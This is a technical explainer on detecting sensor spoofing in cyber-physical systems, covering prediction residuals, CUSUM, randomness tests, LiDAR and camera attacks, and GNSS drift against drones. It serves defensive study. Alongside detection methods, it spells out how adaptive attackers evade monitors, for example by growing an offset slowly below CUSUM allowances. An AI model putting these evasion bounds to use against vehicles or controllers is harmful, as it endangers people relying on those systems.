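A step-size check is the simplest case. It predicts that the next reading will equal the current one, so the residual is the step between them. A better predictor leaves smaller residuals on clean data, which allows a lower limit on the residual.

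Improving the prediction takes more than the last reading. In the earlier temperature example, the readings had a standard deviation σ of 6 °C and an hour-to-hour correlation ρ of 0.98. The best linear prediction from the last reading moves it slightly towards the long-run mean m:

x̂(t+1) = m + ρ[x(t) − m].

Its residuals have a variance of σ²(1 − ρ²), or 1.43, compared with 1.44 for the steps. To do much better, the predictor needs other information, such as the time of day, sunlight and wind.

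The predictor's inputs include the attacker's false readings. With perturbations p(t) and p(t+1) on two successive readings, this predictor's residual changes by

p(t+1) − ρp(t).

With a budget of 1.2 °C, the effect depends on what the perturbation was an hour earlier.

| Perturbation | Previous hour (°C) | This hour (°C) | Change in residual (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 0 | +1.2 | +1.20 |
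| Reverses | −1.2 | +1.2 | +2.38 |
| Continues | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.02 |
| Stops | +1.2 | 0 | −1.18 |

As with step sizes, a constant offset shows up only when it starts and stops, because every prediction in between is based on a reading that already includes the offset. If extra information reduced the standard deviation of the clean residuals to 0.3 °C and the limit was 0.9 °C, the start of the attack would raise an alarm 84% of the time.

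A prediction from day-old readings would leave the full offset in the residuals for the first 24 hours, as the seasonal difference does. But the residuals on clean data would have a standard deviation of 4.7 °C, almost four times the offset.

### Including the system's own actions

A 10 kWh battery that is 40% full and can charge or discharge at up to 5 kW could be anywhere from 0 to 90% full an hour later, depending on what the controller did. A false reading of 60% would therefore look normal to a monitor that ignored the controller's actions. If the controller's log records an hour of charging at full power, the predicted charge is close to 90%, and the false reading leaves a residual of about −30 percentage points.

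If a false temperature reading makes the controller charge the battery at the wrong time, the log is still useful as long as it records what the equipment did and not just what the controller requested.

A defender who uses a trained predictor should check how strongly the residual responds to actions. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested three world models (neural networks that predict how a scene will change) on Push-T, a simulation in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. They kept the video the same but gave each model either the correct actions or their opposites.

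The wrong actions raised the average error in all three models. At three-quarters of full strength, LeWorldModel's error rose about thirtyfold, from 0.008 to 0.25, while the errors of DINO-WM and JEPA-WM rose by only 1.4% and 0.8%. Increases that small show up in an average over 256 episodes, but a monitor would probably miss them in a single episode.

### Predicting internal features instead of raw values

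A thermometer produces one number at a time, but a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000. Many of them depend on details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of leaves. Video monitors therefore often predict internal features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image. As Hristov and colleagues write it, the error is

S = d(p(f_C(x), a), f_T(x)),

where f_C computes the internal features of the earlier frames, f_T computes those of the frames to be predicted, p is the predictor and d is a measure of distance. LeWorldModel reduces each image to 192 numbers. Its prediction error is also called surprise.

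Internal features can make a tiny perturbation easier to detect. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) altered Push-T images so that LeWorldModel's internal features would indicate a false block position about 17 pixels from the true one. No pixel changed by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the altered images looked the same as the originals. In 73% of scenes, a separate network that read the block's position from these features put it closer to the false position than to the true one.

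Moving the block in this way required a shift of 7 to 18 units in the internal features, while random noise shifted them by at most 0.42. In raw pixels, the attack would be hard to tell from ordinary prediction error. It stands out in the internal features because misleading the system that uses them requires a large shift.

A monitor that predicts the network's internal features can't check anything those features leave out. An attacker who can control the features may also be able to make them match the predictions.

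A detector can also compare internal features without predicting them. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for self-driving systems on pairs of consecutive frames from three cameras. It labels each pair as clean or as one of three known attacks: blurring, electromagnetic interference or ghost objects. It worked well in simulation with just two frames, but a detector trained on specific attacks may miss new ones.

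### Comparing a model's outputs on predicted and received data

The monitor can also run the model on both the predicted data and the received data, and compare the results. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) does this for video. The detector estimates the optical flow, which is how each part of the picture moved between an earlier frame and the current one. It then shifts the earlier frame's pixels to match, making a "pseudo-frame" that imitates the current frame. If the model's outputs for the two frames differ too much, the detector raises an alarm.

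For a model that draws boxes around objects, the detector measures overlap by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. Two 10 × 10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 units out of 120 and score 0.67. The detector finds the best match for each box in the pseudo-frame and averages the scores.

Xiao and colleagues report an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false frame looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. When the attacker calculated the perturbation for each frame separately, the AUC was 97–100%, even if the earlier frames were also false. Using five earlier frames instead of one raised every result to 100%.

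The pseudo-frames were only rough copies. In one task, their average pixel error was 0.045 whether the earlier frame was clean or false. The attack was visible in the model's outputs because a perturbation designed for one frame does not have the same effect after its pixels have moved.

Larger perturbations were harder to detect in some tasks. With one earlier frame, the AUC for object detection fell from 98.3% to 83.5% as the limit on the perturbation rose from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. This may be because stronger perturbations remain more effective after the shift. Using five earlier frames raised the AUC at the limit of 32 to about 95%.

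An adaptive attacker would try to make the model give the same false output for the current frame and for every pseudo-frame. This is difficult if the attacker can change only the current frame, because the pseudo-frames take their colours from an earlier frame. The attacker can then influence the pseudo-frames only through the motion estimate, and the detector adds random noise to that estimate.

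An attacker who controls every frame can more easily use an adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) argue in *That Person Moves Like A Car* that a patch can defeat AdvIT because the same pattern stays on the object from frame to frame. They did not test this, but it follows from how AdvIT makes its pseudo-frames, since a patch that moves with the object appears in the pseudo-frame too.

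Visual foresight applies the same idea to controllers. A predictor generates the next frame from earlier frames and actions, and the monitor compares the controller's action for the generated frame with its action for the received one. For example, a battery controller might receive a temperature of 16.2 °C when the predicted value was 15 °C. That difference may be normal, but an alarm is reasonable if it changes the decision from charging at 2 kW to discharging at 3 kW. This test ignores errors that don't affect the decision, but it can raise false alarms when the controller is already close to switching.

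The temporal-dependency test for speech doesn't need a predictor. The monitor transcribes the first half of a recording by itself and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. In a clean recording, the two should match except perhaps for a word at the cut. If a perturbation causes the whole recording to be transcribed as "unlock the front door and turn off the alarm", the first half alone may produce something quite different. An attacker who knows where the cut will be can optimise the first half separately, so the monitor should choose the cut at random.

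### Objects that move like something else

A patch that stays on a car can hide the change in the car's appearance from one frame to the next, but the car still moves like a car. Man and colleagues' detector, PercepGuard, uses this motion to check the labels a self-driving system gives objects. The system draws a box around each object in every frame, and PercepGuard's neural network predicts the kind of object from the box's position, height and width over time. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the system's label.

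The attacker in the simulated tests wanted the system to label a car as a person, which could make the vehicle behind brake hard on a motorway. The patches were up to 60 × 60 pixels in a 416 × 416 pixel image.

| Attack | Data | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of PercepGuard | Real driving | 99.6–100% |
| Adaptive, 20 × 20 patch | Real driving | 98.7% |
| Adaptive, 40 × 40 patch | Real driving | 90.3% |
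| Adaptive, 60 × 60 patch | Real driving | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, 60 × 60 patch, PercepGuard also given velocities | Simulated driving | 99.4% |
| Same, and attacker also falsifies the vehicle's own speed | Simulated driving | 85.3% |
| Same, and attacker falsifies both the vehicle's own speed and the other car's relative velocity | Simulated driving | 72.7% |

The study's summary reports 99% detection of adaptive attacks with 5% false alarms, but these figures come from different tests. The false-alarm rate was 5% on the real driving data, where PercepGuard detected 86–99% of adaptive attacks. It was about 8% on the simulated data, where using velocities raised detection of the largest patch to 99%. Even at 5%, a vehicle that tracked 200 objects an hour on a busy road would get about ten false alarms in that hour.

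The adaptive attacks worked by changing the shape of the boxes. A car travelling at the same speed as the vehicle behind it hardly moves in the picture, and neither does a person standing in front of a stopped vehicle. If the patch makes the car's box tall and narrow, the two cases look alike. The vehicle's own speed distinguishes them, because a person on foot can't keep pace with a vehicle moving at 30 miles an hour. The speed serves the same purpose here as the action log does for the battery.

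Man and colleagues also tested the attack on real vehicles, showing false images on a screen behind a truck or with a projector. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the other two, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, which is a normal speed for a pedestrian.

PercepGuard needs about five frames to reach a decision. The researchers calculate that this takes 0.17 seconds with a camera that records 30 frames a second, but their own data had only five frames a second. PercepGuard therefore learned to recognise movement that lasted closer to a second, and capturing that movement with a faster camera may take more than five frames.

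### LiDAR objects that appear from nowhere

LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and represents the surroundings as a cloud of points. An attacker with a laser can add points that look like a car. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, checked for such objects with a method they call 3D-TC2. It works as follows:

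1. A motion predictor takes the last 20 point clouds and produces a map of the road from above, with a predicted label such as "vehicle" or "background" for each cell.
2. An object detector finds objects in the new point cloud.
3. The monitor places each detected object on the map and counts the labels in the cells it covers.
4. If the most common label doesn't match the object, the monitor raises an alarm.

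A fake car that suddenly appears a few metres ahead is absent from earlier sensor data, so the map shows background there. The prototype detected more than 98% of fake cars.

3D-TC2 did worse in a later comparison. In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that it still detected about 98% of fake cars but only 48–57% of fake pedestrians, and raised false alarms on about 20% of clean frames. They attribute this to its reliance on an object detector, which often draws poorly fitting boxes around small objects.

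ADoPT works with the points directly. It estimates how the points in earlier frames have moved, shifts them to where they should be now, and adds them to the new frame. It then groups nearby points into clusters. A cluster that contains only new points may be fake, because it matches nothing in the earlier frames. ADoPT detected 95–98% of dense fake objects, including pedestrians, with false alarms on 4.5% of clean frames. For fake cars made of only a few points, it detected 85% with a 9.3% false alarm rate.

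ADoPT took 2.1 seconds per check, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. The researchers could cut this to 0.7 seconds, but with some loss of accuracy. At the lower false-alarm rate, one check every two seconds would produce about 80 false alarms an hour. Real objects can also appear suddenly, for example when a child runs out from behind a van.

Both studies added the fake object to a single frame. If the object stayed in later frames, the first false frame would become part of the history used to check the next one. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the fake points as soon as the monitor finds them, to keep them out of the history. This would help only if the monitor caught the object when it first appeared, and a false alarm could delete a real pedestrian from the data.

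### Attacks that last for several seconds

Existing equipment can keep a LiDAR attack going for several seconds. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) provides a large test set of such attacks, built from recordings of real roads. The attacks last 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds, and alternate with clean periods of the same length. Some add a fake vehicle based on points from a real one, while others remove a real vehicle's points.

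ATLAS tests object detectors and gives no detection rates for attack monitors, but it shows how using past frames affects the results. In the test with the densest fake vehicles at a fixed place on the road, detectors that used a single frame reported the fake vehicle 32–37% of the time, and detectors that combined several frames reported it 45–54% of the time. But multi-frame detectors did better when points were removed. In the widest removal attack, they missed the real vehicle 50–59% of the time, compared with 68–77% for single-frame detectors.

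An attack's success rate also changed as the attack continued. One detector combined the current frame with the three before it. Removing points hid the vehicle about 47% of the time when only the current frame was false, and about 90% of the time after four false frames. The rate fell to 15% as soon as a clean frame arrived, although the other three frames were still false.

The part of ATLAS closest to a prediction check is a memory module that estimates which parts of the scene should be occupied and compares this with the new points. It slightly reduced the success rate of removal attacks, for example from 87% to 82% in the widest attack. But in five of six tests it raised the success rate of fake-vehicle attacks, in one case from 24% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because detectors are often trained on scenes with objects pasted into them, so inserted objects come to look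 normal. Inserted vehicles are also harder for a monitor to detect than removed ones, because real vehicles constantly come into view but rarely vanish in the open.

In half of the tests with fake vehicles, the fake stayed at a constant distance and angle from the LiDAR. This might reveal the fake when the vehicle carrying the LiDAR brakes, because the gap to a real car ahead would normally grow. ATLAS did not test such a check, which would require a predictor that uses the vehicle's own speed.

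### One false frame, every frame or a false goal

Bhosikar and colleagues directly tested how well prediction error detects a sustained attack. They attacked a planner built on LeWorldModel. The planner tries out possible actions in the model and picks those whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. Altering the camera frames by at most 4 per pixel cut success in Push-T from 87% to 35%, and altering the goal image within the same limit cut it to 32%. Random noise twice as large had no effect.

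The prediction error responded very differently. For each kind of attack, the researchers measured how much the error increased in 498 clips and what share of those clips it would flag at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| False images | Increase in prediction error | Clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One camera frame | 23–132 times | 100% |
| Every camera frame | 2.8–5.6 times | 42–59% |
| Goal image | No prediction to compare | None |

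A single false frame makes the block seem to jump 17 pixels and then jump back. If every frame is false, the block seems to move normally from a false starting point, like the temperature with a constant offset. The error still rises somewhat, perhaps because the attacker calculated each perturbation separately, or because the false block moves before the agent seems to touch it. Adding up these errors over time, as CUSUM does, might detect more of these attacks.

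The false goal image leaves no residual because the model never predicts it. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal image with the first camera frame. That could show unexpected changes in the background, but it can't confirm the block's position, because the block is meant to be somewhere else in the goal image. Storing a copy or a digital signature of the goal image when the operator sets it would protect it more directly. The same applies to fixed inputs in other systems, such as the battery capacity or target temperature entered in a home energy controller.

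### Errors that rise without an attack

Prediction error can also rise when nothing is wrong. Hristov and colleagues changed the colours in Push-T images while everything stayed in place. In DINO-WM, a moderate colour change raised the average error by 80%, compared with 1.4% for reversed actions. The colour change also had the larger effect in the other two models. Outside a simulation, sunset or the entrance to a tunnel could have a similar effect on camera images.

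When V-JEPA2, a video model, was tested on clips of colliding and falling objects, a colour change that lasted for the whole clip slightly lowered its average prediction error. Repeating a single frame, as a frozen camera would, raised it. The size of the error therefore doesn't prove that a video is authentic or that something impossible has happened.

The clearest example is a simulation of a falling ball. The ball fell towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stopped at that height or kept falling. Two of these outcomes are physically impossible: stopping over the gap and falling through the platform. In both settings, V-JEPA2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. Falling through the platform therefore produced a lower average error than stopping on it, which is the normal outcome.

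The researchers used 24 other versions of the scene to set a single error threshold and applied it to 256 new ones. The threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the normal clips, including every clip in which the ball came to rest on the platform. Separate limits for different conditions can reduce false alarms, as they do for step sizes, but they would not solve this problem. If normal events have larger errors than impossible ones, any upper limit that catches most of the impossible events will also flag most of the normal ones.

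Before using a predictor as a monitor, the defender should test whether its error rises for the falsifications that matter, and how much more it rises than for harmless changes. For a battery controller, this might mean comparing the error from a false state-of-charge reading with the error from an unusually cold day or a new appliance.

### Checking a predicted future before acting on it

Prediction error can only be measured once the next observation arrives. Some robots generate a short prediction of the future and use it to choose their actions, so a check on the prediction itself could stop a harmful action earlier. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, tested such a check on LingBot-VA, a robot model that generates its prediction by starting from random noise and gradually removing it.

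One detector measures how much more the model would change a finished prediction at low noise levels. Distorted predictions need more correction than natural-looking ones, which need little. This method doesn't require a clean version for comparison, but it can't establish whether a natural-looking prediction is correct.

An attacker who ignored the detector could easily distort the prediction. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the detector caught 62% of these attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At budgets of 0.2 or more, it caught all of them.

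Chen and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker on four tasks. The attacker tried to distort the prediction while keeping the detector's score low, and the researchers varied the weight on the second aim. They measured distortion as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the internal features of the clean and false predictions, so 0 means the features point in the same direction.

| Weight on avoiding detection | Distortion | AUC of the detector |
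|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.156 | 31% |
| 8 | 0.064 | 6% |

The researchers conclude that the defence works, because avoiding detection reduced the distortion from 0.279 to 0.064. The third row weakens this conclusion, because the attacker kept 56% of the original distortion (0.156) with the AUC already below 50%. At that AUC, the detector usually scored false predictions as more natural than clean ones. In a separate test, random noise with a budget of 0.2 caused a distortion of only 0.013.

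It is unclear how much harm a distortion of 0.156 would do. A much stronger attack on LingBot-VA's predictions lowered its success rate only from 97.8% to 96.6%, because it kept receiving new camera images and could correct its mistakes. A planner that relied on its predictions for longer might have less chance to recover.

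## Adding up small deviations, and how far slow drift can go

Most of the checks so far apply to each time step separately, and an attacker can get past them by moving slowly. Suppose the limit on hourly temperature steps is 3 °C and the true temperature is rising by 1 °C an hour. The attacker can then increase the false offset by 2 °C every hour. After five hours the reported temperature is 10 °C too high, and no step has exceeded the limit. If the true temperature is falling by 1 °C an hour, the attacker can increase the offset by 4 °C an hour. Once the offset is large enough, the attacker can hold it constant.

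A comparison with normal May temperatures would probably catch an offset of 10 °C, but not one of 3 °C. Slow drift has also worked outside simulations. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) cites a demonstration in which false satellite positions slowly led a yacht off its route.

### Adding up the residuals

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the residuals so that small ones can add up to an alarm. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. In the form that Bonczek and colleagues use, the total after step k is

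S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + |r_k| − b),

where r_k is the residual and b is an allowance for normal error. The total starts at zero and can't go below it. The monitor raises an alarm when S_k exceeds a threshold τ, and then resets the total to zero.

For example, let b = 0.5 °C and τ = 4 °C. Assume there is no noise, and that the predictor takes the last reported temperature and adds the true change for the next hour. Clean residuals are then all zero, and during an attack each residual is the change in the false offset since the previous hour. An attacker who wants the largest possible offset after ten steps can add 4.5 °C in the first, which brings the total to exactly 4, and 0.5 °C in each of the other nine. The offset is then 9 °C. In general, the most an attacker can add in n steps without an alarm is

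τ + nb.

A plain limit of 3 °C on each residual would allow an offset of 30 °C in ten steps. After 100 steps, the largest undetected offsets are 54 °C with CUSUM and 300 °C with the plain limit. CUSUM greatly slows the attacker, but the offset can still grow by b at every step for as long as the attack continues.

*A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026), a study of clocks that take their time from navigation satellites, gives a formula for the delay. If every residual has the same size z, the alarm comes after

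⌊τ/(z − b)⌋ + 1 steps,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If z is no larger than b, it never comes. With the same b and τ as before, the formula gives the following results.

| Growth of the offset per step (°C) | Steps until the alarm | Offset at the alarm (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 41 | 24.6 |
| 0.5 | Never | No limit |

Attackers do best when they work slowly. The timing study examines a slow attack in which its CUSUM test never raises an alarm, so the detection delay depends on a different monitor.

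### Choosing the allowance and the threshold

Noise in real residuals limits how small the allowance can be. If clean residuals follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, their average absolute size is about 0.8σ. If the allowance is smaller than that, the total climbs on clean data until it causes a false alarm, however high the threshold. An allowance of 0.5 °C therefore works only if σ is below about 0.63 °C.

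Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, worked out how to set both numbers when a monitor watches several sensors. They combine the residuals into one score,

z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r,

where r lists the residuals and Σ describes their normal sizes and correlations. For a single sensor, z is simply (r/σ)². With m sensors the average clean score is m, so b has to be larger than m. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, the total stayed bounded when b was 5% above m and grew without limit when b was 5% below it.

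They then calculated the threshold that would give a chosen false-alarm rate for each allowance.

| Allowance b | τ for 10% false alarms | τ for 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 3.96 | 12.32 |
| 3.45 | 3.37 | 10.03 |
| 6.00 | 0.25 | 4.10 |

The false-alarm rates in simulation were within about one percentage point of these targets. A small allowance lets weak, persistent deviations add up, but it needs a high threshold, which delays the alarm for large deviations. Even a 2% rate is high for a home controller, since hourly data would produce about 175 false alarms a year.

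A common rule, given by Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, is to set the allowance to half the shift the defender most wants to detect. This rule applies to a version of CUSUM that keeps the sign of each residual and has separate totals for positive and negative deviations. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an allowance of 0.5σ and a threshold of 5σ give one false alarm per 465 readings on average. The software maker SigmaXL calculates that these settings detect a shift of 1σ after an average of 10.4 readings. A plain limit on each reading, with the same false-alarm rate, would need about 52.

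If σ is 0.3 °C and the false offset grows by 0.3 °C an hour, the offset is about 3 °C when the CUSUM alarm goes off and about 16 °C when the other alarm does.

Keeping the sign of each residual matters for detecting slow drift. A steady residual of 0.3σ moves the signed average by 0.3σ but raises the average absolute residual by only about 0.04σ, because the much larger noise mostly hides it. The absolute version is better for perturbations that keep reversing, which largely cancel in a signed total. A monitor can run both with little memory or computation, since each total is a single stored number.

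All these false-alarm rates depend on clean residuals continuing to behave as they did in the baseline. The guarantee in *OT-DETECT* (2026), which applies CUSUM to attack scores, requires that clean data not push the total upwards on average, whatever happened before. A temperature predictor that is 0.3 °C too warm throughout a foggy week could break this condition. *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection* (2026) sets the allowance equal to the average clean score, which leaves no margin for such errors. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), which uses CUSUM to recognise ships' radio transmitters, reports that the false-alarm guarantee does not hold from one day to another and that the detector needs readjusting. The defender should test CUSUM on long stretches of clean data from different seasons, because a model error too small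 to notice in one hour can add up over a day.

### The worst an undetected attacker can do

Murguia and Ruths also compared CUSUM with the chi-squared test, which raises an alarm whenever the score z for a single observation exceeds a limit α. They assumed an attacker who knows the system, the predictor and the detector, sees the true readings as they arrive and can alter every sensor. This attacker can replace the natural residual with another at each step.

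Under the chi-squared test, the attacker can hold the score at α indefinitely. Under CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold once, but must then keep the score at b. Because the score is a squared residual, the ratio between the largest long-run deviations under the two tests is

√(α/b).

In the reactor simulation, with both tests set to 2% false alarms, α was 9.83 and the allowance b was 6. The ratio √(α/b) was 1.28, so CUSUM reduced the worst deviation by about 22%. An allowance of 3.15 would have given a ratio of 1.77 and a reduction of 43%, but would have required the higher threshold in the table. For a two-sensor example, Murguia and Ruths write that the chi-squared bound is at least twice as large as the CUSUM bound. Their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1 times, so they may have left out the square root.

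They point out that the attacker has to know the current CUSUM total to raise it exactly to the threshold, and that knowing it would require the complete history of observations. This requirement protects the defender only from the initial jump. A score equal to b leaves any total unchanged, so the attacker can cause the long-run deviation without knowing the current total.

These limits on the deviation exist only if errors in the system die away. For a single quantity, let F be the share of an error that remains after one step, and let each step add a new error of at most a. The total error can't exceed

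a(1 + F + F² + …) = a/(1 − F),

provided that F is below 1. The simple temperature predictor described earlier has F = 0.98, so its limit is 50 times a. A constant offset of 25 °C would leave a residual of only 0.5 °C, which makes the limit useless in practice. For a battery's charge or a vehicle's position, F is 1, since an error stays until something corrects it, and a steady attack can push the error up indefinitely. If F is above 1, as for a pendulum balanced upright, the error grows faster and faster. CUSUM can't provide a long-run limit in either case.

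### Residuals that have stopped being random

The signs of the residuals can also reveal an attacker who holds them just below the limit. Clean residuals should be positive about half the time, in no particular order, whereas these all have the same sign. The chance that ten independent clean residuals all have the same sign is 1 in 512.

Bonczek and colleagues look for this with two tests on a sliding window of residuals. The signed-rank test ranks the residuals by absolute size, from smallest to largest. It then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately, and raises an alarm if the two sums differ too much. The runs test counts the stretches in which the residuals keep rising or keep falling. A window of 100 clean residuals should contain about 66 such stretches.

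The signed-rank test limits how often the attacker can use the largest allowed residual. The attacker does best by putting some residuals at the limit on one side and all the others just on the opposite side of zero. The residuals at the limit get the highest ranks, so they must be few enough for the others to balance them. In a long window, the smallest 71% of residuals hold half of the total rank (0.71² ≈ 0.5), so at most 29% can be at the limit. With a plain limit of 3 °C, the test reduces the largest average residual from 3 to about 0.9 °C.

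In simulation, the researchers falsified a ground robot's speed readings in two ways. One attack shifted the residuals slightly to one side and reduced their spread. The other made the residuals repeat a pattern of three rises and a fall. All the tests aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | Alarms without an attack | Alarms during the shift | Alarms during the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | 3.9% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
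| Runs | 4.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Plain limit on residuals | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CUSUM | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

Each of the first two attacks showed up in only one test. A third passed both randomness tests but was caught by CUSUM, so the monitor needs all three tests. The researchers also drove a real robot past a restricted area while falsifying its heading in two different attacks. Both attacks sent the robot into the area without being detected by the plain limit, but in each case one of the randomness tests detected the attack. A window of 100 readings took five seconds at the simulated robot's sampling rate, but it would take about four days in a system that takes hourly readings.

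*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) presents CUSIGN, which serves a similar purpose without storing a window. It compares each score z with the median clean score. One counter goes up by 1 when z is above the median and down by 1 when z is below it, but never drops below zero. A second counter does the reverse. When either counter reaches its threshold τ, the detector records an alarm and resets that counter to zero.

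Each CUSIGN counter should record these alarms even on clean data, on average one every τ(τ + 1) steps, which is every sixth step for τ = 2. The detector reports an attack when the alarm rate moves outside its normal range, in this case 9.9% to 23.5%. In the simulated attacks, the attacker replaced the noisy residuals with small, steady ones. That would keep z below the median at every step, so one counter would record an alarm every second step and the other none. CUSIGN detected both a constant perturbation and one whose sign alternated, while the CUSUM alarm rate stayed normal.

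CUSIGN doesn't use the size of z, so an attacker could make the largest scores much larger without changing how often scores exceed the median. Bonczek and Bezzo therefore recommend combining CUSIGN with CUSUM. An attacker who knows about CUSIGN can also leave the natural noise in place and add a small drift, which changes the signs much less than a steady residual does.

### Finding the moment when drift begins

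Change-point detection estimates when a signal's behaviour changed. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) applied it to a simulated drone that navigated by satellite. Starting 100 seconds into the flight, an attacker gradually moved the reported position towards a false one over 50 time steps.

The detector monitors the controller's value estimate, which is the expected reward given the controller's current situation and action. After each new estimate, the detector updates the probability that the last change happened one step ago, two steps ago, and so on. A long period without change becomes more probable if the new value fits the average of that period. If several values in a row don't fit, a recent change becomes the most probable explanation and the detector raises an alarm.

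In normal flights, the value estimate approached zero as the drone neared its goal. After the attack, it stayed low. Over 20 test episodes, the detector had close to perfect accuracy and did better than limits on the satellite signal, the Page–Hinkley test (a relative of CUSUM), and a neural network trained on normal flights. But this attack had an obvious effect on the value estimates, which Panda and Guo describe as abrupt. A false route on which the drone seemed to make normal progress might not affect the estimates, and the researchers did not test one.

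A simpler method averages recent prediction errors. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) predicts a simulated drone's motion from its last state and control commands, and raises an alarm when the average error exceeds its mean in clean flights by 2.5 standard deviations. When a false offset in the motion sensors was slowly increased, the alarm came on average 6.8 seconds before the flight became visibly unstable. The median position error at that point was still below 0.12 m, and there were no false alarms in 20 clean flights.

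This monitor had the advantage of control commands that the attacker had not altered. The paper also measures success by the time left before instability, but an attacker can steer a drone somewhere else without making it unstable.

### Why an independent reference limits the offset

Longer averages can reveal weaker drift, but the offset keeps growing while the defender waits. If it grows by v at each step and the clean residuals have standard deviation σ, the average residual reaches three standard errors after about

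n = (3σ/v)² steps.

By the time the attack is detected, the offset is nv = 9σ²/v, so halving the drift rate v doubles the offset. With σ = 0.3 °C and v = 0.03 °C an hour, detection takes 900 hours and the offset reaches 27 °C. A seasonal baseline would raise an alarm sooner, but only after the offset had grown to several degrees.

Predictions from past readings already include the offset, so the CUSUM allowance limits how fast the offset can grow but not how large it can become. If the prediction comes from a source that the attacker can't alter, such as a second thermometer on separate wiring, the residual contains the whole offset. With b = 0.5 °C, τ = 4 °C and no noise, any constant offset above 0.5 °C would then eventually trigger an alarm, and an offset of 1 °C would trigger it at the ninth reading.

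References also have errors, which can grow too. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) calculated the effect for a group of drones, which can check their satellite positions against radio measurements of the distances between them. If an attacker shifts every drone's reported position by the same amount, the distances between the reported positions stay the same, so the check does not detect the attack. One detector of this kind flagged only 1 of 60 attacked flights, although its false-alarm rate was 5%.

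The remedy is an anchor, an independent estimate of position, such as one from a camera that recognises landmarks at known places. Suppose the anchor's error can grow at a rate of up to γ, the flight lasts for time T, and the attack starts at t_s and moves the reported positions at a constant speed v. We can then find the slowest detectable attack in three steps.

1. Without an attack, the anchor and the satellite position can differ by γT at the end of the flight. The alarm limit must be at least that high to avoid false alarms.
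2. In the worst case, the anchor drifts in the same direction as the attack, which hides part of it. The difference at the end is then v(T − t_s) − γT.
3. This exceeds the limit only if v(T − t_s) − γT > γT, or v(T − t_s) > 2γT.

Dividing by T − t_s gives the threshold speed:

v* = 2γ/(1 − t_s/T).

If an anchor drifts by up to γ = 1 cm/s, the flight lasts T = 600 s and the attack starts at t_s = 120 s, the threshold is 2/(1 − 0.2) = 2.5 cm/s. An attacker who stays just below this threshold for the remaining 480 s can move the drones by almost 12 m without triggering an alarm.

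The hidden displacement is 2γT no matter when the attack starts. An attack that begins at 300 s can move at up to 4 cm/s, which also gives 12 m. The defender can reduce this distance by using an anchor that drifts less or by correcting the anchor more often. Correcting it every minute would cut the hidden displacement to 1.2 m, if the correction comes from a source such as a surveyed landmark. Correcting the anchor from the satellite position would copy the false offset into it.

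In Park and Yoo's simulations, the threshold speed rose by 2.66 cm/s for each 1 cm/s of anchor drift, almost exactly the predicted 2.67. Random error in the anchor added another 1.3 cm/s, so the slowest attacks would go undetected even if the anchor did not drift. The formula assumes a constant speed, and an attack that started slowly and accelerated took 5.7 times as long to detect.

An anchor can help locate other drones as well as raise an alarm. In simulated flights of eight drones, an attack at 20 cm/s moved the whole group about 10 m without triggering the autopilots' built-in alarms. Four of the drones had anchors, and Park and Yoo combined these with the distances between drones to locate the other four with a median error of 0.39 m. They also found that a monitor of each drone's motion sensors and satellite readings detected all 20 attacked flights at every speed tested, from 2 to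 20 cm/s, but it raised a false alarm in one of ten clean flights and couldn't show where the drones really were.

Anchors that fail together give much less protection. When 10% of them shared the same error, the detection rate fell from 100% to 17%. An attacker can defeat the method by controlling at least half of the anchors, or with an attack that starts at the same moment as the anchor's drift and follows the same path.

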